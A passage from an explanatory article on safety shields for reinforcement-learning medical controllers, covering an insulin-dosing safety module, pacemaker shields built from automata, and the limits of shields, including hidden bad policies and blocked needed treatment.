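where $g_t$ is the latest glucose reading and $g_{t-1}$ the one before. If glucose has risen from 171 to 180 mg/dL, the module increases the dose by 77%. If glucose has fallen from 95 to 90, it cuts the dose by 28%. Below 80 it stops insulin altogether. It also applies a factor of 0.8 after 8 p.m. and 0.6 in the hours before 3 a.m., because the agent isn't told the time and so can't learn to be more careful at night.

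Stopping insulin when glucose is below 80 works like a simple shield, but unlike such a shield, the rest of the module can increase a dose. This helps after an unannounced meal, when rising glucose is the only sign of food, but a false rise from sensor noise also leads to more insulin. The module does not forecast the effect of the larger dose, and the harm it could cause has no proven limit.

In the simulator, the system's median time in range was 11 percentage points higher than that of a conventional controller that received meal information, and its median time below 70 was 0.75%, compared with 2.9%. No virtual patient using the system fell below 50 in ten days, while those using the conventional controller spent 0.3% of their time there. Zhao and colleagues did not test the agent without the module, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the policy. They also trained a separate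 policy for each patient, which took more than 4,000 simulated days, or about 11 years.

### What a shield can hide or block

A shield enforces whatever its designer wrote, including any mistakes. A shield built from the same automata as Komp's dual-chamber pacemaker would contain the refractory fault he found there and enforce the wrong timing at every beat. The designer can also omit a requirement, such as a limit on high glucose.

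Könighofer and colleagues reply that a shield needs to model only the features that affect safety, so its model can be much smaller than the one needed to find the best treatment. The shield also stays separate from the agent, so engineers can check it once and keep it when they retrain the policy. This reply is more convincing for pacemakers than for insulin, because most pacing rules concern events and times that the device itself records, while an insulin shield has to predict how a particular patient's body will respond.

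An agent can also perform well with a shield despite having learned a bad policy. In the Mobitz II simulations, the trained agent often tried to pace right after an atrial beat, when pacing is forbidden, and the shield stopped it. The added beats were well timed, but the agent had not learned the rule. If a software fault disabled the shield, those forbidden pulses would reach the heart.

Developers can address this by counting blocked actions and testing the policy in a simulator without its shield. Penalising blocked attempts might teach the agent to avoid them, though in one grid-world test by Alshiekh and colleagues, agents penalised this way settled for a worse route. Shields also have a limited ability to improve poor treatment. In the diabetes testbed, PCPO with the predictive shield still kept glucose in range only 35% to 45% of the time, because the shield chooses among actions the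 policy already favours.

The most serious objection to shields in medicine is that they may block treatment a patient needs. For example, a rule against sudden changes in vasopressor dose protects most patients with sepsis, but it could prevent the system from raising the dose fast enough if a patient's blood pressure collapses.

Alshiekh and colleagues' method guarantees that the agent always has at least one permitted action if the patient behaves as the model assumes. But that action may be safe only by the automaton's rules. For example, waiting may satisfy a rule about dose changes while the patient deteriorates. Sometimes no action meets every rule, in which case Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement if possible. For the vasopressor, a designer could allow larger increases when blood pressure is very low, or let a clinician override the limit. Either exception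 makes the specification more permissive, so the designer has to check what else it allows, such as a large dose in response to a faulty pressure reading.
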